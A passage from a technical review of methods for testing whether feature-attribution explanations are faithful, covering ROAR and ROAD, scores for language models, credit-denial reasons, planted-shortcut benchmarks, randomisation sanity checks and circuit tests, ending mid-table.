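ROAD ("remove and debias") fills in the removed pixels so that the holes are hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours twice the weight of the diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. When several missing pixels touch, it solves for all their values together. It then tests the original network without retraining it.

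Rong and colleagues compared how eight attribution methods ranked when the most important pixels were removed first and when the least important were. When they filled the removed pixels with a single colour, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero, and one method was the worst of four in one order and the best in the other. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Retraining also had little effect on the rankings, as those with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining step, and ROAD then took less than 1 per cent of ROAR's running time.

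The new filling also changes what the score measures. ROAD tests how much the model depends on a pixel's exact value when its neighbours are available to estimate it. Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes partly by the blue sky around them. If we remove scattered pixels of sky, the filling restores the blue from their neighbours and the output hardly changes, even though the network uses the sky. Agreement between two removal orders also does not show that either ranks the methods correctly. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

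*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that ROAR and ROAD scores still depend on the shape of the removed area. It blurs the attribution maps or replaces each value with the highest value nearby, without using the model again. Neither step can add information about the model, yet ROAR scores often improve, and ROAD scores improve in most comparisons. A better score is not necessarily wrong, since smoothing could make a noisy map easier to use. But smoothing also produces larger connected holes, which are harder to fill from the surrounding pixels. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Haufe and colleagues note that an explanation can still score better on both tests by highlighting suppressor variables.

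Another option is to prepare the model for missing features during its original training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a specified set of changes within a chosen tolerance, and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. For deletion, the model must have been trained on texts with missing words. This avoids testing the model on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain an existing model without such training.

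### Scores for language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution for such a model has no definite meaning until someone specifies five things: the score to explain, what stays fixed, which output it concerns, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit.

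Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If any earlier token can receive credit, most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Nguyen measured the same effect on 120 factual questions. When all earlier tokens could receive credit, the model's own words received 29 per cent of it and the question received 25 per cent.

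An attribution that mostly credits the words the model has just written can mislead a developer who wants to know why a summary contains an invented fact. The developer may conclude that the source document played no part. To find out what in the document led to the error, the developer has to keep the generated words fixed and assign credit only to the document.

Nguyen's rule is therefore that a test should change only the features that can receive credit, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same score that the attribution explains. For a whole answer, the test should measure how likely the original answer is after the prompt changes. If the model instead writes a new answer, the test no longer measures that score.

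Even a test that follows this rule can reward something other than correctness. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Researchers introduced these versions because deleting all the top-scoring words at once produces unnatural text. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and blanks out the rest inside the model. Soft comprehensiveness blanks out each word with that probability instead. Both measure how much the model's next-token predictions change.

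Soft sufficiency is flawed because halving every score halves the expected number of words it keeps, even though the ranking of the words stays the same. On film reviews, it kept 80 words on average with random scores and about 20 with four gradient-based methods. Random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better, while the gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, got less than 0.09. The measure therefore rated random scores as clearly more faithful, although they contain no information about the model.

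Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, then averaging the results over many shares. Random scores now came last for sufficiency on both models, Llama and Mistral. But for comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. No method was clearly best for sufficiency, and the methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the models need context or because the methods rank the top words wrongly.

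How researchers average the results can also change which method ranks first. Huang and Chan's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, its lead depended on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Scores on BoolQ ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4, while every score on the other four datasets was below 1. Without BoolQ, the Value Zeroing method would have had the highest average and Grad-ELLM would have come fourth.

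Language models can also respond to missing text in ways that image classifiers don't. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model may answer from knowledge stored during training, whatever words we mask, and that unnatural text may make it refuse to answer. Suppose we give a model a passage that says Paris is the capital of France, then ask it for the capital of France. If we delete the passage, it will still answer "Paris". Comprehensiveness would be close to zero whether the model never used the passage or used it when available and relied on memory otherwise. If the model refuses to answer the altered prompt, the probability of "Paris" will fall sharply, and the deleted words will look important even if the model only reacted to the unnatural text.

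Researchers often respond to these problems by reporting several scores. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies infidelity, deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency to six language models, though on only seven prompts. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes a benchmark that ranks attribution methods across multiple settings, which makes it harder for developers to pick the one setting that favours their method. But we can't use a combined ranking to decide whether "superb" or "never" is the right rationale for the film review, because the two scores measure different things.

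### What each score takes an explanation to claim

Shanklin and colleagues argue that disagreement of this kind is not merely measurement error. In their account, every score of this type makes three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing scores in this form, including these six:

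| Score | Inputs compared with the original | Favourable response | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | The attribution predicts the change in the score | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced by a baseline | Sets with higher total attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | The score falls | One comparison |
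| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion curve | Top features restored step by step | The score is high early on | Weighted average |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Random changes to low-ranked features | The score hardly moves in either direction | Weighted average |

These choices are necessary because a rationale can be read as more than one claim, and we can judge it only once we know which claim is meant. The rationale "never" could mean that the output depends on this word, which is true of the film-review model, or that this word is enough to support the output, which is false. The output doesn't depend on "superb", but that word is enough to support it.

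Shanklin and colleagues consider two other reasons the scores might disagree. The first is that people have different ideas of faithfulness, for example if some want an explanation to match the model's internal computation and others want it to match the model's behaviour. They reject this reason for these scores because all of them judge an explanation by the model's outputs. The second is that the scores are imperfect measurements of the same quantity. They reject this because each formula defines a different quantity, so the scores would disagree even if we measured them perfectly.

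The proof uses a model with four yes-or-no features and three attributions for it. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the disagreement does not depend on unusual model behavior.

Measurement problems still matter. The collapse to 0.5 per cent in the ImageNet experiment and the success of random scores in Huang and Chan's test are faults in the procedure, whatever the explanation was supposed to claim. Shanklin and colleagues separate these problems from the question of which claim to test. Their framework also leaves out ROAR, because ROAR changes the model as well as the input.

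They recommend choosing between scores by considering the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and the purposes it serves. They try this out on the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

### The reasons on a credit-denial notice

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing the reasons in these notices. The method groups related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. It uses Baseline Shapley to divide their difference in risk among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

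Shanklin and colleagues describe a case in which this may not help the applicant. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
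| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would reduce the risk more. The applicant's total is 9.5 points above the reference. If the bank refused everyone more than 6 points above it, correcting the utilisation alone would bring the applicant down to 5.5 and secure approval, but correcting either of the listed factors alone would not. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

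The scores from the start of this section give conflicting rankings here too. Resetting the two factors named in the notice to the reference lowers the risk by 5.5 points, while resetting utilisation and missed payments lowers it by 7, so utilisation and missed payments score better on comprehensiveness. The notice's pair scores better on sufficiency, because keeping only those two factors and resetting the rest leaves 5.5 points of risk, compared with 3 for utilisation and missed payments.

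In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. The official interpretation says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can name only factors that the system scored, and can't leave out one that was a principal reason. Giving a plausible reason that played no part in the decision therefore breaks the rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but these requirements still apply.

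The law does not specify how to choose the principal reasons when factors interact. The official interpretation requires no particular method, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation gives two example methods, both of which pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

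Shanklin and colleagues think the first example supports comparing applicants with people close to the threshold. One purpose of the notices, to show applicants where they fell short, also supports this. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a comparison, but its published illustration uses a profile with a favourable value, at the 75th percentile, for every feature. An applicant compared with such a strong profile could receive a reason about a factor on which they already match people who only just qualify.

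When factors interact, no single way of scoring them suits every purpose. Shapley shares avoid counting the same effect twice, whereas the falls in risk from correcting each factor alone add up to 13.5, more than the total of 9.5. But people who want to correct errors or improve their applications need to know which changes would help most. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always show this. Suppose the bank adds a 4-point penalty if an applicant has either a short credit history or high utilisation, and this applicant has both. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so both factors would score zero for it.

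The scores also depend on how the bank groups features. In the original case, if the bank combined credit history and utilisation into one factor, that factor would get the full 4 points and come first on the notice, even though the model and the applicant would be the same.

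## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Scores based on changing the input are indirect because they depend on how a model reacts to altered inputs. Comparing an explanation with a record of what the model actually uses would be simpler, but ordinary datasets don't contain one. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The centre stamps the time in a corner of its images, and more of its patients have cancer, so the model could learn to rely on the timestamp. The labels wouldn't reveal this, because they record only who has cancer. A radiologist could outline the tumours, but the model may use other parts of the image.

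Developers who suspected that a model relied on the timestamp could add it to some images, remove it from others and compare the outputs. They use explanation methods to find artefacts they haven't thought of, but for those nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore test the methods on cases where they know the answer, because they have either planted something for an explanation to find or made sure that there is nothing to find.

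### Signals planted in the data

Wilming, Budding and colleagues built each of their 64-pixel images from three layers:

$$x = \lambda_1 a y + \lambda_2 d \rho + \lambda_3 \eta.$$

Here $a$ is the class-related pattern, $y$ is the class (−1 or 1), $d$ is the distracting pattern, $\rho$ is its random strength, and $\eta$ is noise. The weights $\lambda$ add up to 1. The ground truth is the set of pixels where $a$ is not zero. With $\lambda_1 = 0.08$, the classifiers were almost perfect. With $\lambda_1 = 0$, the images contained no class information, and no explanation method did better than chance, as expected.

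They scored the explanations in two ways. The first is the measure described earlier, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second is more lenient towards omissions, which makes sense because a model may need only some of the relevant pixels. It takes the lowest cut-off that keeps at least 90 per cent of the irrelevant pixels below it, then calculates what share of the pixels above it are relevant. Suppose 20 of the 64 pixels carry the signal, and an explanation gives the same positive score to six of them and zero to everything else. It gets 100 per cent on the second measure but 0.65 on the first, because 14 relevant pixels are tied with the irrelevant ones. Both measures ranked the methods similarly.

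Two extensions of the Pattern method to neural networks did best on single images. But the map each produced for an image barely resembled that image and closely matched the average map over all images. The signal in this benchmark is in the same place in every image, so a method can score well by describing the dataset as a whole.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) makes the task harder. Its images contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, against independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. In the simplest version, each class has its own shape in a fixed place. In others, the shapes' position and rotation vary from image to image, or the class depends on a combination of two shapes.

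One score is the share of an explanation's total importance that falls on the shape. If 70 of 100 units do, the score is 0.7. Another score, the earth mover's distance, treats importance as piles of earth and measures the work needed to move them onto the shape. Importance just outside the shape therefore adds less to the distance than the same amount farther away.

They also scored a Laplace filter, which marks abrupt changes in brightness and doesn't use the model. In two of the versions with smoothed noise, the filter beat nearly all the explanation methods. If a method can't beat such a filter, a good match with the shape is no evidence that the method's maps contain information about the model.

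Other researchers added artificial lesions to real brain scans and trained networks to classify them. Gjølbye and colleagues point out that these lesions have more organic shapes than tetrominoes and that the surrounding anatomy varies. In studies of transfer learning, where a network trained for one task is adapted to another, Wilming found that explanations matched the ground truth better when more of the network's layers were retrained, and when the earlier training had used images or texts from the same field. A benchmark's result therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on the explanation method.

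For language models, Haufe and colleagues describe a gender-balanced collection of texts. The model has to classify the texts by gender, so the gendered words are the ground truth. In "She sold her car" and "He sold his car", an explanation should mark the pronouns. If it regularly marked "car" for one gender, this would point to a bias in the explanation method or a bias the model had already learned from other texts.

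### What the data contain and what the model learned

A model may learn to use something other than the full signal planted in its data. Suppose pictures of one class always contain a T-shape made of four blocks in the upper left corner, and the others never do. A network could tell the classes apart using just one of the blocks. An explanation that marked only that block would be right about the network but miss three-quarters of the shape that the test treats as ground truth, so it would score worse than an incorrect explanation that marked the whole shape.

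A model may also need pixels outside the ground truth, such as those in the upper right corner of the 64-pixel images, so LIME's low score on that benchmark doesn't show that it misidentified the pixels the model used.

High accuracy doesn't show which features a model learned if any one of several would be enough to achieve it. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier test that used pictures of dogs and birds, with each animal always shown against its own type of background. The test's designers had found that their model was very accurate on the background alone, and concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data, it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together.

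They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which compares attributions between pairs of models trained so that a feature should matter more to one than to the other. One of these models classifies backgrounds, and the objects in front of them also indicate the class. In Yang's benchmark, the object should get a high score, but the model could classify every image correctly without using it.

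Researchers who study internal mechanisms can avoid this problem by building a network to run a known algorithm. If a network learns from data, researchers need to check separately what its outputs depend on before anyone looks at an explanation.

### Forcing a model to use a shortcut

Zhou and colleagues make every feature useless except one that they add to the images. They keep each image's original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to the images whose new label is positive. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random, so only the artefact can predict them. A model that guessed on 200 test images would have less than one chance in $10^{40}$ of getting 95 per cent right, so a model that accurate must use the artefact.

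In their main experiment, they trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of birds. The artefact was a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks passed 95 per cent accuracy. For these, they calculated the share of the total score that fell in the region $R$ that the artefact could affect:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |e_i|}{\sum_i |e_i|},$$

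where $e_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The region counts even in pictures without the artefact, because a model can recognise a negative example by the absence of a watermark.

The share should have been close to 100 per cent, but none of the five methods consistently came close. SHAP had the highest average, 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. Its results varied with the type of artefact, and methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A developer trying to understand a negative output could therefore look in the wrong place. None of the methods reliably found the less visible artefacts, which people most need help finding.

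Zhou and colleagues also made the original features partly useful by raising $r$. If Shapley values divide a perfect model's accuracy between the artefact and the rest of the image, the artefact should get a share of at least $1.5 - r$, or 70 per cent when $r = 0.8$. SHAP followed this trend for watermarks but not for the other artefacts. This is a weaker criticism of SHAP, because SHAP divides a single output rather than the model's accuracy, so its shares need not match those calculated from accuracy.

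Another test applied the same idea to beer reviews. The reviews were randomly labelled positive or negative, then every article was changed to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones, so only the articles could reliably predict the label. The networks were over 97 per cent accurate. A network's attention weights determine how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, and people often treat them as an explanation. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention, so attention was almost no better than chance at finding the only words that mattered. One reason may be that this network mixes information from neighbouring words before it calculates attention, so a weight on "beer" could partly reflect the article in front of it.

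### Looking for an unknown shortcut

Zhou and colleagues knew where the artefact was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations can alert someone who doesn't. In one of their tasks, networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, and a hospital tag appeared on the training images of children before puberty. The researchers measured each network's dependence on the tag directly:

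$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x^{\text{tag}}) = c \mid f(x) \neq c\bigr),$$

where $c$ is the class that had the tag in training and $x^{\text{tag}}$ is the image with the tag added. This is the probability that adding the tag changes the model's decision to $c$. They used networks with scores above 0.85 as shortcut models and networks with scores below 0.1 as normal models.

They then compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

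| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal models on the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps of both shortcut models and normal models highlighted the tag. On a dog-breed task, the gradient maps of normal models matched the tag slightly better than those of shortcut models (0.76 compared with 0.71). The normal models' maps may still be correct, since a tag can change a probability without changing the decision. But someone who took a highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut would often be wrong. When the shortcut was a blurred background, all the methods did poorly at revealing it.

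In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave shortcut models a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without any, so explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV clearly rejected the shortcut models, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes, so it helps only if the user already suspects a particular shortcut.

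In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each artefact, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a second network to tell the two kinds of model apart, using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy was between 71 and 89 per cent, depending on the artefact and the type of explanation, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With heatmaps, it did well even on images of the shortcut's class that lacked the artefact.

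They also found a flaw in the measure of similarity to the ground truth. In a toy example, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965, compared with 1 for an ideal heatmap. Their own test gave the noise 51 per cent, about the same as guessing.

However, the second network needs many examples of models with the same artefact, which a developer can't provide for an unknown shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues show that the information exists, and leave to future work the problem of making it useful to people.

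### Watermarks that carry no information

The false alarms may come partly from how images look. *Feature salience* tests this with 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. In one type of training data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared. The researchers trained 25 networks on each type of data, then tested every network on all three types to check how much it depended on the watermark. The table gives the probability that a network assigns a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

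| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark equally common | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

These networks did much worse when the watermark stopped being informative (first row), which shows that they had learned the shortcut. If attributions reveal shortcuts, the watermark should get much higher scores in these networks than in the others. The researchers divided the average score per pixel in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, for all three types of network and all five attribution methods.

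The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative or equally common in training accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent. A Laplace filter and raw pixel brightness, neither of which depends on the network, responded to the watermark much as the attributions did.

These heatmaps may still be partly correct. The networks trained on pictures without watermarks did worse on pictures with them (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark affected their outputs. The experiment is better evidence that a developer can't tell from a highlighted watermark whether the network has learned a shortcut, is compensating for a nuisance or is reacting to something new.

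Another result is harder to reconcile with the usual reading of heatmaps. The researchers reversed the numerical code for brightness, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before, but GradientSHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave the watermarked area lower scores than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks. The baseline may be part of the reason. If it is zero, Integrated Gradients compares the picture with black under the original code and with white under the reversed one.

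### Networks with nothing to find

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

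The gradient and GradCAM maps changed in both tests. GradCAM uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Its maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector.

The results for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. But when they included the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they began randomising layers. Someone who only looked at the maps could have mistaken a broken network's explanation for a working network's.

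#### Problems with randomisation tests

Heatmaps for two different models can look alike and both be correct. For the linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ at the input $(0, 5)$, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives $(0, 5w_2)$, so the first feature scores zero whatever the weights are. Similarly, if the background pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are zero, only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores, even for a random network. These scores correctly describe how the output differs from the output for a blank image, but the digit's outline in the heatmap is not evidence of what the network has learned.

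*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore used pictures with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another the digit. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so this version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

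Passing a randomisation test proves little, because a meaningless heatmap can pass. A method could use the network's weights only to seed a random number generator and display the resulting noise as a heatmap, which would change completely whenever the weights changed.

#### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found activity in its brain that seemed related to the photographs. The analysis had tested so many places in the brain that some were bound to seem related by chance.

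*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces this using BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested many summaries of its internal activity for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the .05 level, a threshold that about one in 20 tests will pass by chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these results.

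In the paper's other result, a probe, which is a simple classifier, was trained on a random network's internal activity and predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than chance. Repeated testing alone doesn't explain this. The network hasn't learned anything about sentiment, but its activity still depends on the words it receives, so the probe could learn that certain words are positive. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that sentiment can be predicted from the activity, but it can't support the false claim that the network works out the sentiment.

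The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure errors. If $q(f)$ is the network's answer to a question $q$ and $q(e)$ is the answer that the explanation $e$ implies, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[D\bigl(q(e), q(f)\bigr)\bigr],$$

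where $D$ measures the difference. For a heatmap, the questions might be how much the output would change if someone covered various parts of the image. The researchers should then report the remaining error and its uncertainty, and compare the result with an explicit alternative.

Which network to compare with the trained one depends on the claim. A network with random weights shows how much of a result comes from the input and the architecture. Randomising only one block of layers can show whether the result depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained network can show when the result appeared during training. To calculate a p-value, we can apply the same method to $B$ random networks, count how many ($k$) score at least as well as the trained one, and take $(k + 1)/(B + 1)$. With 19 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is .05.

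For probes, the paper reports that a test of this kind removes some false discoveries and makes other effects much smaller. It also calls passing the test a low bar, because an explanation can fit the trained network better than it fits any random network while an incompatible explanation fits the trained network just as well. The explanation is then not identifiable, and more evidence of the same kind will not show which one is correct.

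### From constructed tests to real data

A failure on constructed data is enough to refute a general claim. For example, if a method misses a watermark that a model certainly uses, then the method does not always find what models use. Success is harder to generalise, and Haufe and colleagues accept that benchmarks only partially validate a method, because no set of artificial data can cover every real situation.

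SHAP's success in the bird experiment depended on the type of artefact, so its score for watermarks is little guide to how it would perform on blur. Planted signals also tend to stand out. *Feature salience* warns that bright artificial lesions could make explanation methods look better than they are, and recommends benchmarks in which the informative features blend into their surroundings. Its own results are limited too, because it used one standard network design and each method's default settings.

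Real shortcuts are also rarely the only useful feature. A model trained on random labels has to use the artefact, but a model trained on real X-rays can combine a timestamp with signs of disease. People may then disagree about how much of the score the timestamp should get. The most relevant test uses the same kind of images, network and training as the real application. Zhou and colleagues recommend such a "dry run" on models that are certain to use known features, before applying the method to the model of interest.

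### A test plan for an X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital uses a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Technicians mark the corner of each image with a letter, and the hospital wants to know whether a heatmap method would reveal a network that relied on the letter. The claim to test is that the network's output depends mainly on the letter if more than half of the heatmap's total score falls on it.

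| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Planted signal | An L or an R in the same corner of every image, with the same size and brightness, covering 2 per cent of the image. A coin toss decides each label: "pneumonia" images get an L and "healthy" images an R |
| Control | The same X-rays with their real diagnoses, and an L or an R chosen at random |
| Models | 30 shortcut models and 30 control models with the hospital's network design and training procedure |
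| Check of dependence | Swapping the letter changes at least 95 per cent of a shortcut model's decisions. In a control model, swapping or deleting it changes at most 5 per cent of decisions, and the average probability by less than 0.02 |
| Score | Share of the total absolute score that falls on the letter, averaged over the same 200 new images for every model |
| Pass mark | Above 50 per cent for all 30 shortcut models and below 50 per cent for all 30 control models |

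Before calculating a heatmap, the hospital should replace any model that fails the dependence check. Otherwise, it could blame the method for correctly showing that a supposed shortcut model ignores the letter.

Every image has a letter, so the shortcut models can't rely on the absence of one. Both groups of models are tested on the same images, so an edge detector would give identical maps for both and fail, however clearly it outlined the letter. A heatmap method that put 65 per cent of the score on the letter in shortcut models and 60 per cent in control models would also fail, because it would raise a false alarm every time it was applied to a control model.

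The number of models matters more than the number of images, because the hospital wants to draw a conclusion about models. A method that detects 90 per cent of shortcut models would detect all 30 about 4 per cent of the time ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$). A perfect result is therefore reasonable evidence that the detection rate for this shortcut is above 90 per cent. The same calculation applies to false alarms.

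The hospital should repeat the test with a fainter letter, a blurred background and labels that are only partly random. It should also run a blind version, in which one person chooses the artefact and another tries to identify it from the heatmaps, because the method is mainly meant to find shortcuts that nobody suspects. If the method passes and then highlights the letter when applied to the hospital's own network, the developers can swap the letter in real X-rays and see whether the diagnosis changes.

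## Checking explanations of a model's internal mechanism

A heatmap that passes the hospital's test can show that a network relies on the letter, but not how the network turns the letter into a diagnosis. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how by studying the computation inside the network. It could also distinguish two networks that compute $x_1x_2$ by different steps, which no test of inputs and outputs can do.

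Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, split a mechanistic explanation into a claim about what algorithm the network runs and a claim about where in the network that algorithm runs. For example, someone might claim that an image network recognises rectangles because some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part checks that there are four right angles. This could be wrong about the algorithm, if the network actually compares the lengths of the sides, or about the location, if the supposed edge detectors do something else. Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, while others propose an algorithm and then search the network for it.

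### Three tests of a circuit

The parts of a language model's circuit are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process the information at each word. The circuit also includes some of the connections between them. Researchers test the circuit by switching off the rest of the network and seeing what changes. Let $M$ be the whole network, $C$ the circuit, and $F(S)$ how well the network performs the task when only the parts in $S$ are working.

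| Test | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour | $F(C) \approx F(M)$ |
| Completeness | Removing any parts $K$ of the circuit affects the circuit and the whole network equally | $F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K)$ for every $K \subseteq C$ |
| Minimality | Every part $v$ makes a difference, at least once certain others are gone | $F(C \setminus K) \not\approx F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))$ for some $K \subseteq C$ |

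(This is a third meaning of completeness, unrelated to the axiom for attributions and to the ability of a method to explain every output.)

Suppose parts A and B can each produce the right answer alone, and part D does nothing. The circuit {A} is faithful but incomplete, because removing A breaks the circuit, while the whole network still works because of B. The circuit {A, B, D} is faithful and complete but not minimal, because D is unnecessary. Only {A, B} passes all three tests. A developer who tested only for faithfulness might find {A}, delete it to remove an unwanted behaviour, and see no change.

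Researchers can switch off a part of a model by setting its activity to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) warns that this choice can change the results and which circuit a search finds. It cites research in which many published circuits failed strict tests of whether they were sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

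Researchers also differ in which connections they keep. Many keep every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit, including those the search did not select. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A high faithfulness score may therefore come from testing a much larger circuit than the one in the explanation.

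### Copying a sum from one run into another

A circuit can pass all three tests without anyone knowing what it computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows how to test a claim about which algorithm a network uses. One example is a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $a + b$, stores the result at some location $L$, and then adds $c$.

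The network outputs 6 when we run it on $(1, 2, 3)$. We then run it on $(4, 5, 6)$ and record the internal state at $L$, which should represent $4 + 5 = 9$. Finally, we run it on $(1, 2, 3)$ again, but replace the state at $L$ with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be $9 + 3 = 12$. This procedure is called an interchange intervention.

An output of 12 would be weak evidence here, however. Every number in the second input is 3 higher than in the first, so copying the sum of any two numbers would raise the output from 6 to 12. Copying from a run on $(4, 6, 9)$ separates the hypotheses:

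| What the state at $L$ holds | Predicted output |
|---|---|
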